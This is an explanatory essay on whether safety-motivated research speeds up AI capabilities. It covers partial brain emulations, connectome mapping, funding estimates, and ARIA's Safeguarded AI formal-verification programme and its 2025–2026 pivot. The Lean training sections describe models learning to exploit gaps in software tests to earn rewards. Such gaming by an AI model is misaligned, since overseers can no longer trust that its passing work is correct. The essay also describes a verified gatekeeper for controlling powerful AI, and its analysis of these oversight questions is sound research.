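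Benson-Tilsen is concerned about partial brain emulations, which are working models of some of the brain's mechanisms but not of a whole person. They need not talk or think. An accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron would count. He also includes the tools and knowledge that would let someone make a partial emulation.

He expects partial emulations to come first because some parts of the brain are much harder to study than others. Regions deep inside the brain are harder to study than those near the surface, and rare cell types are harder to study than common ones. Electrical signals take milliseconds, while changes in gene activity can take hours and affect how a neuron behaves afterwards. Researchers will solve these problems at different times, so a project that runs out of money or ideas will probably have solved only some of them.

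Suppose a brain emulation requires solving ten separate problems, and a well-funded project has an independent 80% chance of solving each. The project would solve all ten only 11% of the time, and 89% of the time it would solve at least half but not all of them. If instead a single breakthrough would solve all ten, and the project had an 80% chance of making it, the project would never end up partway. Benson-Tilsen accepts that emulation research might be good if such a breakthrough were possible, but considers it implausible.

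A brain emulation provides the safety benefit only if almost all of it works, because a copy that lacks some part of human psychology might be intelligent without being decent. Benson-Tilsen's illustrations of this are fanciful, but there are real examples in medicine. One form of frontotemporal dementia can destroy a person's sympathy for others while leaving their memory largely intact in the early stages. An AI company, however, can take one useful mechanism from an incomplete emulation and combine it with the systems it already has.

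He concludes that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems would be quite bad, and that the value of the research stays negative until it fully succeeds. These percentages are illustrative. Nobody knows how complete an emulation must be before it becomes useful to AI, and the threshold could be 60% as easily as 5%. If it were 60%, many failed projects would do no harm.

### Filling the gaps with machine learning

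A team that can't measure some mechanism may train a substitute for it, which Benson-Tilsen thinks makes matters worse. Teams will be strongly tempted to do this, because researchers will probably never be able to record the activity of every cell in a human brain, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The report proposes studying small animals to learn how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, then using that knowledge to fill in what can't be recorded in larger brains.

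Suppose a team doesn't know how a certain type of neuron changes while a person sleeps. The engineers could train an artificial rule for those changes until the emulation remembers well the next morning. Many rules would give it a good memory, but few would match the one in the person's brain. After enough substitutions like this, the emulation might behave just like the person for 30 seconds and then gradually drift away as it learned in ways that no human does.

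The training would have made the emulation more able and less human, and it would also have shown AI companies how to do the same. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a 2019 workshop where Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, raised a similar possibility. He suggested there might be very capable emulations that aren't quite human, and that giving up some humanity might even bring an advantage.

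### Would AI companies have any use for the pieces?

AI companies may have no use for a partial emulation, because today's AI became very capable with artificial neurons that barely resemble real ones. Benson-Tilsen thinks few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far because brain emulation hasn't advanced far enough to yield much. He may be right, but this explanation makes his argument hard to check, since the harm he predicts would appear only after emulation had advanced a long way.

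A commenter on the essay objected that AI companies are already improving their systems without help from brains. The commenter argued that the companies will build advanced AI anyway unless governments ban it, and that a leak matters less under a ban. Benson-Tilsen replied that the plan to use emulations assumes an emulated person would have some important ability that AI still lacks. If so, the project must put that ability into a computer before the project is finished, and others could then take it. If AI already has the ability, the emulated person has no decisive advantage.

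This is a good reply to people who hope that an emulated person would outthink AI. It is less convincing if the emulation's main advantage is that people can trust it. An emulated researcher who was no better than an AI at designing experiments could still be valuable for checking the AI's work, and an AI company might learn nothing new from the emulation's parts. But ordinary human researchers already exist and people can trust them too, so the emulated researcher's main advantage over them would be speed.

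He also replied that a ban would be easy to evade. Small groups can study the theory of intelligence without large computers, so regulators would struggle to notice them, and emulation research could become a respectable way to do the same work.

### Are wiring maps safer?

Byrnes thinks connectomics, the part of emulation research that maps how neurons connect, is worth speeding up. His argument depends on a distinction between two parts of the brain. He thinks the cortex, the folded outer layer, runs a large learning algorithm. The hypothalamus and brainstem, deep inside, contain the circuits for innate drives such as hunger and the wish for company.

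A map of the cortex would mostly show the results of learning. Similarly, an AI model's weights are the product of training, and someone who had only the weights would struggle to work out how to train a better model. Researchers also already have a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and a vast number of papers on how the cortex is built. Byrnes therefore expects a complete map to add little to the understanding of how the cortex learns.

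The deeper regions, by contrast, contain many specialised circuits. In a comment under Benson-Tilsen's essay, someone who is evidently Byrnes estimated that there are a few thousand groups of neurons, and that researchers carefully describe about ten more each year. At that rate, finishing would take several centuries. A complete map would show researchers which groups to study first. Byrnes hopes that this will reveal how the brain produces kindness, so that developers of brain-like AI could give it something similar. He wants that discovery to come long before anybody works out how the cortex learns.

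Marblestone and Payne, who also support the idea, say in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that existing maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. They think those circuits could help people design better reward functions for AI. They argue that RLHF trains a system's outward behaviour and seems to leave its internal drives untouched.

Byrnes supports mapping brains, but he agrees with Benson-Tilsen that a project aiming for a true human emulation would first produce dangerous capabilities. However, a funder may not be able to pay for the mapping alone. For example, Byrnes recommended the work of a company called Eon, which was mapping brains and also trying to simulate them from the maps. He hoped it would succeed at the mapping but doubted that it would manage the simulation.

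Benson-Tilsen lists connectomics as a possible exception to his argument, and says he believes in it "a little bit". He notes that a wiring map alone can't produce an emulation, so his general argument doesn't apply to it. But he thinks publishing a map would probably make partial emulations easier, and that human cortex may differ from mouse cortex in ways that matter. A published model of the fruit fly's visual system somewhat supports his concern, because its makers started from the wiring and trained the unknown parts until the model could do a visual task. But such work is still far from helping AI companies, which have long had better ways for a computer to detect motion.

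The disagreement is partly about the prospects of alignment research. Byrnes thinks people should accept a small risk of speeding up AI if the research is likely to teach them something important about making it safe. Benson-Tilsen has little hope that alignment research will succeed soon, so he has less reason to accept that risk. He also distrusts such tradeoffs because safety researchers and their funders have misjudged them before. Byrnes thinks this history justifies suspicion, but that people should still assess each proposal.

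On the evidence so far, Byrnes has the better argument about wiring maps. He explains what a map records and why AI companies would gain little from it, while the case against him is mostly that something unexpected might turn up. The safety benefit is also uncertain, because people may build very capable AI well before a map is ready. As of 2026, Byrnes expected a basic map of a human brain in about 2040, or 2050 or later with less funding.

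### Can a project contain the byproduct?

Benson-Tilsen considers three ways a project might keep partial emulations secret or avoid making them, and thinks none would work.

One is a closed project that publishes nothing until it has a human emulation. He thinks such a large and complex effort would take many years and be very unlikely to stay secret. Staff leave and take their knowledge with them, and outsiders who learn only that something is possible will try to do it themselves. The Manhattan Project had wartime security and lasted only a few years, yet Soviet spies obtained its bomb design. An emulation project would probably need to keep its secrets for much longer. It would also lose the help of outside neuroscientists, which matters more for a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

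Secrecy might still delay a leak, which has some value. If a project kept its methods private for five years, and AI companies would have found them useful throughout, it kept those methods from speeding up AI during that time. The argument against the closed project is strongest for a team that needs decades, and weaker for one that is close to finishing.

Another approach is to copy the brain without learning how it works. A team with a perfect scanner could record and simulate every atom in a brain, and if the simulation failed, the team could close the project and share nothing. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this is logically possible but thinks no real project could work that way, because it would need shortcuts, and people find shortcuts by understanding what they can leave out. He admits that he gives little argument for this. The commenter, evidently Byrnes, argues that even the fastest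 modern computer can't run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating each of the original machine's transistors, and a brain is far more complicated.

Sandberg and Randal Koene, who founded the Carboncopies Foundation to promote emulation, were more hopeful at the 2019 workshop. Wiley reports that they concluded emulation research might not help AI much. Wiley explains that the research could depend more on reproducing the low-level workings of neurons than on discovering the brain's algorithms. A commenter under Benson-Tilsen's essay made the related point that researchers can read every number inside a language model and still don't understand how it thinks.

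Benson-Tilsen argues that people can exploit a copy of a brain without understanding it. A team that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex, which somebody else could enlarge and train like any other AI system. But mouse cortex, for example, evolved to fit a mouse's brain, and nobody has shown that a thousand times as much of it would learn proportionally better, or learn at all.

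The remaining idea is to emulate only the brain's fast electrical activity and leave out the slower changes that let it learn. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* gives the usual reasoning. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster, too fast for chemicals to spread beyond the tiny gap between two neurons. Fast thought must therefore depend on electrical signals and what happens at those gaps. A project limited to this fast activity would not reveal how the brain changes with experience, which is the knowledge AI companies would most want.

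But Benson-Tilsen thinks an emulation that can't learn loses most of the value of emulation. It might be accurate for a second or 30 seconds, but not for ten minutes, and it couldn't form new concepts or lasting memories. He thinks a human emulation that stayed accurate for one minute would be about as useful as a modern language model, which people already have. Another commenter suggested combining many short-lived copies, each doing a little work and passing on the result. Benson-Tilsen asked whether anyone was even 20% confident that 30-second humans combined this way could save the world within five years, and said the answer might change his mind about research that relies mainly on brain maps.

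The electrical approach deserves more attention than the other two because a small experiment could test part of it. Researchers could emulate a simple animal's electrical activity and measure how long the copy behaves like the original before the changes it leaves out begin to matter. Benson-Tilsen writes that one way he could be wrong is if a useful electrical emulation turns out to be fairly easy.

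He names two other possibilities that don't depend on how the project is designed. Partial emulations might be much harder for AI companies to exploit than he thinks. Or someone else, such as Flourish, a company looking for the brain's core algorithm, might find the dangerous ideas first but not yet have used them to build a dangerous AI. An emulation project would then have little left to leak, and he thinks it could be worth trying to finish one quickly.

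## How much has brain research contributed to AI, and how much would emulation funding add?

The case against unfinished emulations assumes that AI developers could make good use of what neuroscientists learn while working on them. Nobody has built a partial emulation good enough to test this. But AI developers have had about eighty years to learn from the brain, and the ideas they have used so far are some evidence of what they might use next.

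Brain research made an important contribution to AI at the start. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a simple logical switch, and in the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built a machine that learned by adjusting the connections between artificial neurons. Today's neural networks descend from that work.

People disagree about how much brain research has contributed to AI. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a paper by a large group of neuroscientists and engineers, traces all the major leaps in AI to neuroscience. Hassabis et al. (2017), in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, also see a large debt. Demis Hassabis trained as a neuroscientist before he co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. He and his co-authors argue that the brain can suggest new algorithms, and that an existing algorithm is more likely to be worth developing if the brain uses it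 too. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, thinks that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers but that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* agrees with Gershman and estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. PulseAugur, a site that tracks AI news, identifies the memo's author only by a LessWrong username, djbinder.

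### Four ideas that AI shares with the brain

Convolutional networks, which recognise images, are the strongest candidate for an AI method derived from brain research. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some neurons responded to an edge at a particular angle in one place, and others responded to the same edge anywhere within a small area. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built a program that alternated layers modelled on these two types of neuron. Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989, and in 2012 a much larger one won the ImageNet competition and set off the boom in deep learning.

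Fukushima openly modelled his program on Hubel and Wiesel's findings, so neuroscience contributed directly to convolutional networks. But engineers departed from the brain by sliding the same small filter across the whole picture, so whatever the network learns about edges in one corner applies everywhere else. The brain has no obvious way to copy connection strengths from one patch of cortex to another, an objection that djbinder attributes to Gershman.

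The second idea, temporal-difference learning, is a way to improve predictions before the final result is in. Suppose a football fan gives her team a 60% chance of winning at half-time. The team then scores, and she raises the chance to 80%. She could wait for the final whistle to judge her half-time guess, but the later guess already uses more information, so she can move the earlier one toward it. If she moves it a tenth of the way, she gets 60 + 0.1 × (80 − 60) = 62%, and she'll start from there next time her team is in the same position. A computer does the same with the formula

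prediction error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where V is the reward it expects from a situation onward, r is any reward it receives on the way, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave as if they were signalling this error. The neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly, stopped reacting to juice that a cue had predicted, and went quiet when the predicted juice didn't come. This closely matched the method, but Richard Sutton had published it in 1988, nine years before the paper that connected it with dopamine. djbinder traces the method to behavioural psychology and to dynamic programming, a mathematical technique for splitting a long decision into steps. Even *NeuroAI and Beyond* accepts that Sutton and his collaborator Andrew Barto arrived at it independently.

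So the dopamine finding could at most have reassured people. It's hard to say how much that mattered, because engineers already had good reasons to trust the method. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro had used it to train a program that played backgammon nearly as well as the best humans.

Replay has a similar history. A program that learns while playing a video game sees long runs of almost identical frames, and may forget an early level while practising a later one. Engineers can fix this by storing past moves and training on a random mixture of them. DeepMind used this technique in its Atari-playing program and called it biologically inspired, because animals' brains appear to replay recent experiences during sleep. Long-Ji Lin had introduced the technique in 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published their well-known evidence of replay in sleeping rats.

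Attention is the main mechanism of transformer language models. To work out what "it" means in "Anna dropped the vase on the table and it broke", a model gives each word a weight, perhaps 0.8 for "vase" and 0.1 for "table", and combines information from the words in those proportions. The name suggests an influence from psychology, and Hassabis et al. count attention among the ideas that AI shares with the brain.

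But the version of attention that led to the transformer came from a problem in machine translation. Early translation networks squeezed each sentence into a summary of fixed size, so they lost the details of long ones. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the network look back at the original words as it generated the translation. Bahdanau later recalled that he was thinking of translation exercises at school, where a pupil's eyes move back and forth between the two texts. He could make that observation about people without neuroscience.

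People who believe neuroscience has contributed to AI chose these examples, so a random sample of advances would probably show a smaller contribution. djbinder points out that much of the last decade's progress came from better ways to adjust a model during training, select data and use computing power, none of which drew on neuroscience.

The examples also suggest that AI benefits from research into how the brain works in general. Hubel and Wiesel found a general principle by recording one neuron at a time. None of the four ideas needed a wiring map or a detailed simulation of a cell, which emulation researchers want to produce. Hassabis et al. were interested in the brain's general methods, and they distinguished their approach from projects such as Blue Brain, which tried to reproduce the brain's circuits in detail.

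### Two attempts to improve AI by mapping the brain

The US government has already funded a large brain research project to advance AI, the outcome feared as a byproduct of emulation funding. In 2016 its intelligence research agency, IARPA, launched MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks). Jacob Vogelstein, who ran the programme, told Quanta Magazine (2016) that he wanted to "revolutionize machine learning" by working out the brain's algorithms. According to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*, IARPA committed $100 million and recruited three teams to study a cubic millimetre of brain.

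IARPA wanted software that could match human analysts at recognising patterns. A person who has seen a few pictures of an unfamiliar vehicle can usually spot it again in a blurred photograph, which the software of the time could not do. IARPA's *MICrONS* (2022) leaflet describes new algorithms, modelled on the cortex, that were expected to reach human-like performance from small amounts of data. IARPA's *MICrONS* page, however, describes the brain's influence on machine learning since the 1940s as weak.

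MICrONS succeeded as neuroscience. In April 2025, the researchers published papers in *Nature* and its sister journals about one mouse's visual cortex. They had recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then sliced the tissue and imaged it with electron microscopes. The resulting map covers more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million connections. They found, for example, that neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect, even across visual areas.

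The researchers found the same pattern in artificial networks trained on a simple recognition task. Ordinary training already produces it, so engineers don't need a map of the cortex to build it into their networks.

At least one AI method came out of the programme. In 2019, Zhe Li, Andreas Tolias and colleagues, from the team led by Baylor College of Medicine, trained image-recognition networks to treat two pictures as similar when a mouse's visual cortex responded to them in similar ways. The networks did about as well as ordinary ones on clean pictures and much better on noisy ones, and they were harder to fool with deliberately altered pictures. The method used recordings of brain activity and did not need the wiring map. It mostly made networks more reliable, which many people would count as a safety gain, and no leading AI company appears to have adopted it.

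Ideas moved more freely from AI to brain research. The researchers could trace so many neurons only because convolutional networks did most of the tracing. Meanwhile, AI companies made great progress on IARPA's original problem in a different way. In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures and could then recognise many kinds of objects without any further examples. CLIP needed far more data than a person does, which is not what IARPA had in mind, but it reduced the need for an algorithm borrowed from the cortex.

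The disappointing result for AI is only weak evidence that mapping the brain doesn't help AI much. The full map is recent, and brain research can take decades to influence AI. Fukushima's program, for example, came about twenty years after Hubel and Wiesel's first recordings.

Flourish, a private company that Thomas Reardon and Rob Williams founded in 2025, is now making a bigger bet on brain research. Chowdhry's *Flourish* describes its goal as discovering the brain's "core algorithm" and using it to build a much more efficient AI. Reardon is a neuroscientist who earlier co-founded a company that Meta bought for its wristband technology. Flourish raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) cites a *Wired* report that Bezos supplied about a fifth of the money.

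Flourish says that a server's graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the human brain, and it hopes to cut AI's power use to less than a tenth of its current level. This would matter for capabilities because a company could run ten times as much AI on the same power supply. Flourish plans its own neuroscience laboratory, with electron microscopes, to study cortical columns, which are small groups of neurons repeated across the cortex. Some neuroscientists regard them as the cortex's basic computing unit. SiliconANGLE reports that the company expects a breakthrough within five years and first wants to sell a model for consumer devices that keeps learning as people use it.

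The size of the investment makes it more plausible that, as Benson-Tilsen allowed, Flourish will find the useful ideas before an emulation team could leak them. djbinder puts funding for emulation research at perhaps the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so Flourish has raised well over ten years' worth in one round. The investment doesn't show that the plan will work, because venture investors expect most of their investments to fail and accept a small chance of a very large return.

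### How a $100 million project comes to a day

djbinder's estimate multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress by the share of neuroscience that the new money would buy.

To estimate the first share, neuroscience's contribution to AI, djbinder lists the major innovations in deep learning and rates neuroscience's influence on each as strong, weak or absent. A generous count gives neuroscience about 20% of the credit over the whole history, about 5% over the past fifteen years and a negligible amount over the past five. As a check, djbinder compares spending. The world spends $100 billion to $200 billion a year on AI research and development and $2 billion to $4 billion on neuroscience that deals with computation, which suggests a share of about 2% or less. djbinder settles on 3%, with 1% and 10% as the low and high cases.

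For the second share, djbinder counts only research that might interest an AI developer, such as brain mapping and computational neuroscience, and leaves out the much larger spending on disease research. The research that djbinder counts costs $1 billion to $2 billion a year, so $100 million is 5% to 10% of one year's spending.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
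| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Product | 0.05% | 0.21% | 1% |
| Speed-up (product × 365 days) | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The calculation multiplies by a single year because the number of years until advanced AI cancels out. Suppose advanced AI is ten years away and the world spends $1.4 billion a year on relevant neuroscience. If neuroscience accounts for 3% of progress, it contributes about 110 days over the decade. The $100 million is 0.7% of the $14 billion spent in that time, and 0.7% of 110 days is about 0.8 days. If advanced AI is twenty years away, neuroscience contributes about 220 days, but the $100 million is only half as large a share of the spending, so the answer is the same. djbinder's table labels the result as a speed-up "per year of AI timeline", which would make it ten times larger over a decade, but the label appears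 to be a mistake because djbinder explains in the text that the number of years cancels out.

djbinder says that the memo's appendices, including this one, are less polished than the rest and that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of them. The arithmetic is fine, but the assumptions vary in quality.

### Testing the assumptions

The spending comparison is a weak check on neuroscience's share. djbinder reasons that if neuroscience contributed much more than its share of the money, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not funding more of it. But neuroscientists publish most of their results, so companies can use them without funding the research, just as bakers depend on wheat research and fund hardly any of it. The historical count doesn't have this problem, so it is the better reason to believe a figure near 3%.

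The memo also gives inconsistent figures for world spending on relevant neuroscience. The second step uses $1 billion to $2 billion a year, but the spending comparison uses $2 billion to $4 billion for what sounds like the same research. Elsewhere djbinder quotes the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*'s figure of $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience and notes that Claude considered it too low. The central estimate falls to between 0.3 and 0.5 days with $2 billion to $4 billion and rises to about 2 days with $0.5 billion, but none of these changes would affect a funder's decision.

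The 3% is an average, and djbinder thinks the most likely value is zero. For example, the average would be 3% if there were an 85% chance that neuroscience contributes nothing more to AI and a 15% chance that it accounts for a fifth of further progress. A funder who cares about expected harm should use the average, but the most likely result of funding emulation is no speed-up.

djbinder also considers a model in which neuroscience contributes little by little to nothing, and then makes one great discovery. Today's methods might hit a wall, and the missing idea might be easiest to find in the brain. djbinder puts the chance of this at 20% per decade and the gain at five years of AI progress. That is an average gain of one year per decade, or 10%, which raises the speed-up from $100 million to 2.6 days. djbinder considers these numbers generous.

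A 20% chance per decade fits the whole history quite well. At that rate, we would expect one or two great discoveries in eighty years, and the artificial neuron and the convolutional network are reasonable candidates. But both ideas date from 1980 or earlier, which supports djbinder's view that 20% is generous for the next decade.

In this model, the risk is a small chance of a large speedup. The $100 million is 0.7% of a decade's relevant neuroscience funding and has about a 1 in 700 chance of paying for the great discovery, which would bring AI forward by five years. Otherwise, it doesn't speed up AI. Even the 2.6-day average is probably too high, because others might soon have made the same discovery. If Flourish would have made it two years later, the emulation project would bring AI forward by at most two years, and the average would fall to about one day.

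Benson-Tilsen would probably object most to the assumption that emulation research helps AI at the same rate as other neuroscience, since an emulation team has to produce software that does what much of neuroscience only describes. If emulation research were ten times as useful to AI per dollar, the funding would bring AI forward by about 8 days on the central estimate and 26 days on the great-discovery model. To bring AI forward by a month, it would have to be nearly 40 times as useful as average on the central estimate, or about 12 times on the great-discovery model.

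It's hard to find evidence for a multiplier that large. MICrONS had the same budget as djbinder's hypothetical project and was trying to help AI, so it should have comfortably beaten the average, but it produced one method that few people use. A single project can't rule out a 1 in 700 chance, or even a 1 in 10 chance, but it is evidence against the idea that detailed brain data reliably leads to better AI. Much of an emulation budget would also go to microscopes and tissue preparation, which produce wiring maps. The case that these maps help AI companies is weak.

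Delays make the speed-up smaller still. The formula assumes that each dollar affects AI immediately, but djbinder expects extra funding to have basically no useful effect on emulation if very capable AI is less than five years away, because it takes years to hire people and build laboratories. That would also slow anything that leaked to AI companies.

The estimate is least reliable for research on how neurons change with experience. djbinder calls these changes the critical uncertainty in emulation and says nobody has tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron. Researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and measure the molecules inside. On djbinder's figures, $100 million would pay for about a million such measurements, which might be enough to learn the rules if they are fairly simple and specific to each type of neuron. This would be the first serious attempt,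 so its effect on AI could be far from the average for neuroscience.

AI companies might still have no use for the brain's learning rules. They train their models with backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested several learning methods designed to be more like the brain's, and these did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. But those methods were based on guesses about how the brain learns, and rules measured in real brains might do better. djbinder also considers a serious attempt to discover these rules the most valuable thing emulation funders could pay for now, so the spending that would help emulation most is also the most likely to help AI companies.

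## Do formal verification programmes make AI better at reasoning?

Formal verification research can feed into AI development more directly than brain research can, because AI companies already train models on machine-checked proofs. If a safety programme makes these proofs easier to write and check, the companies can use its tools immediately. ARIA, a British government agency that funds a large programme of this kind, has said this publicly and regards it as a benefit. How much the programme speeds up AI depends on what the companies would have done without it and on whether models that get better at formal proof also get better at other tasks.

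### How a proof checker trains a model

A proof assistant is software that checks each step of a formal proof. AI developers mostly use one called Lean. A person writes a statement in Lean's language and proves it with short commands called tactics. After each tactic, Lean shows what is left to prove. When nothing is left, a small core program called the kernel checks the finished proof against the rules of logic. If the kernel is sound, mistakes in most other parts of Lean can't let a false proof through.

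The kernel's yes-or-no verdict makes a good training signal because it usually takes seconds and, unlike RLHF, needs no human judges or fallible reward model. According to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), researchers commonly treat proving like a game in which each tactic is a move that changes what is left to prove.

Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean presents the numbers as 2a and 2b, and the model must supply a number c and show that 2a + 2b = 2c for every a and b. In six of its eight attempts, the model chooses c = a × b, and Lean rejects the proof because the equation fails for most numbers. In the other two, it chooses c = a + b, and Lean accepts the proof.

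If a model attempts a proof eight times and two attempts are accepted, each success gets a reward of 1 and each failure gets 0, so the average is 0.25. A common method of reinforcement learning subtracts this average from each reward, which gives the successes +0.75 and the failures −0.25. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failures less likely. Next time, the model might get the proof right in four attempts out of eight.

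Lean accepts a formula only if it holds in every case, so it is harder to cheat than an ordinary software test. Suppose a programmer tests the model's formula only on 4 + 4. Here a and b are both 2, so a × b and a + b are both 4, and the wrong formula passes. A better programmer would try more cases, but a model that trains on millions of tasks will come across many tests with gaps like this and learn to exploit them.

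If all eight attempts at a theorem succeed, or all eight fail, each attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that theorem. Training therefore uses up theorems quickly, and somebody has to supply new ones of the right difficulty. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) trained a second model to translate olympiad-level problems from ordinary language into Lean. Together with existing collections, the translations provided about 1.5 million formal statements. Lean can check that a translated statement is well formed, but not that it means the same as the original.

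Lean can also give feedback beyond whether a proof is correct. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models at the Chinese video company Kuaishou to read Lean's error messages and revise their proofs. This improved two existing provers by 3.2% and 2.0% on miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, with 128 attempts per problem.

A weakness of pass-or-fail rewards is that a clumsy proof earns as much as an insightful one. Liang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* that such rewards teach models to split a problem into trivial pieces and hand them to Lean's automatic tactics. In one of their examples, the product of three consecutive whole numbers is eight times their sum. A person might call the middle number b, cancel it from both sides, and find that b² − 1 = 24, so b is 5.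 The prover instead showed that the smallest number was at most 6 and had Lean try every possibility.

Liang and colleagues blamed this kind of training for a large gap between general models and formal provers in 2025. On hard university competition problems, the best general models could write correct solutions in ordinary language more than 80% of the time, while the best formal prover solved less than 8%. But in December 2025, ByteDance reported that its Seed-Prover 1.5, which was also trained on whether Lean accepted its proofs, solved 88% of the same problems. Although the reward may encourage clumsy proofs, provers trained with it have improved quickly.

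### Britain's plan for a verified gatekeeper

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds ambitious research that others are unlikely to fund. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began under David Dalrymple. Dalrymple (2024) criticised companies in *Safeguarded AI* for asking a model a finite list of questions and releasing it if the answers look safe, since this reveals little about how it would answer other questions. He wanted a mathematical guarantee covering every plausible situation the system could face.

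His plan was to build a gatekeeper, an AI system that checks what another AI system would do before anyone lets it act. Suppose a grid operator wants an AI controller to balance supply and demand. AI assistants would help engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a safety limit, such as a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Another AI would then search for a proof that the controller stays within the limit, and a simple, verified program would check the proof. If the check failed, nobody would switch the controller on.

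The proof would cover the grid as the model describes it, so it would apply to the real grid only if the model was accurate. Dalrymple's main hope was that, if the method worked, governments and companies might agree to use very powerful AI only inside such a system until the most dangerous period had passed. He thought it could be in everyone's interest to keep that agreement if the period lasted less than fifteen years and the restricted AI delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI during that time.

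Dalrymple expected some of the work to be dangerous. The tools for writing models and checking proofs would be open to everyone, but the machine-learning work would be done in a secure environment under strict confidentiality agreements, with most of its inventions kept as trade secrets. A method for training AI that provably meets a specification would work for whoever wrote the specification, and he warned that success would make AI less prone to accidents but easier to misuse.

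These worries shaped the terms of the machine-learning funding. In April 2025, a preliminary call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £1 million to be shared among up to five teams, which would spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It warned of "substantial misuse risks" if the work succeeded. The main call followed in June. In it, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) offered £18 million to a single organisation, on several conditions:

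- The organisation had to be a British non-profit. Companies couldn't apply directly, and neither could universities, because ARIA didn't expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. They could set up an affiliated non-profit with its own board.
- The board's sole mission would be to make sure that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity at large.
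- The organisation needed security good enough to prevent leaks of model weights and of concrete algorithmic ideas.
- Applicants had to find at least £3.6 million from other funders.

ARIA also asked applicants to predict how their results would improve over two years, taking into account general progress in AI. This is close to asking for the counterfactual speed-up, and few funders do it.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

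ARIA never awarded the £18 million. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team. The abilities a dedicated team would have developed now seemed likely to arrive soon anyway, so funding them separately was worth much less. When a colleague suggested stopping the selection straight away, he quickly agreed.

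The programme then got a new director, Nora Ammann, and a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann attributes the change to the pace of AI progress and to timely international agreement on gatekeepers becoming less likely. The programme will therefore try to strengthen society's ability to withstand harm from AI. ARIA moved the £18 million into the open tools and chose cybersecurity as the first application.

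ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that one assumption behind the original applications, that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, had proved wrong. A gatekeeper works by keeping powerful systems behind it, so it is much less useful if anyone can already talk to them through a chat window.

In September 2026 ARIA opened a rolling call for teams to build security software whose key properties have machine-checked proofs. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will test each finished system by attacking it. The whole programme will end in late 2027.

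So ARIA gave up the largest safety gain it was aiming for and kept the tools, as usually happens in a partial success. But a partly finished verification programme is more useful for safety than a partly finished brain emulation, because a verified firewall protects whoever installs it even if nobody ever verifies an AI system. In an earlier American military programme, components with machine-checked proofs withstood sustained attack by expert hackers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Writing those proofs took enormous effort, and Ammann hopes AI can now do much of that work.

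The change also removed most of the secrecy, because the strict conditions applied only to the machine-learning work that ARIA cancelled. The tools had always been open. Nearly a third of the budget has therefore moved from a project with strong protections against leaks to one that publishes by default. This needn't be a mistake, because the tools are less dangerous than the training methods would have been, but it leaves AI companies free to use most of what the programme produces.

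### Is it good that AI companies can use the tools?

ARIA wants its formal verification programme to make AI better at reasoning. Dalrymple said that AI companies are eager for new and difficult training tasks, and that the programme would release its toolkit "so frontier AI labs can use it to advance formal reasoning capabilities". He called this a win-win because models that are better at proving things with ARIA's tools would also make the tools more valuable.

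He also argued that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than tests, since a proof must cover every case. The even-number example shows why he is right. This matters for safety too, because a model that keeps earning rewards by exploiting gaps in its tests gets a lot of practice at cheating. If companies replaced some of those tests with proofs, their models might pick up fewer bad habits.

But a training signal models can't cheat is also better for making them more capable. A company that trains on flawed tests wastes some of its computing power teaching models to exploit the flaws, and training on proofs wastes less. Dalrymple's argument shows that the gain in ability would be real, but not that safety would gain more than capabilities.

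A correct proof can also leave out something important if the specification is incomplete. If a firewall's specification omits one type of message, a model can prove that its firewall meets the specification even though the firewall lets those messages through. Ammann accepts that people will have to shift their attention to the specifications and assumptions, and the thesis includes funding for work on helping people audit them.

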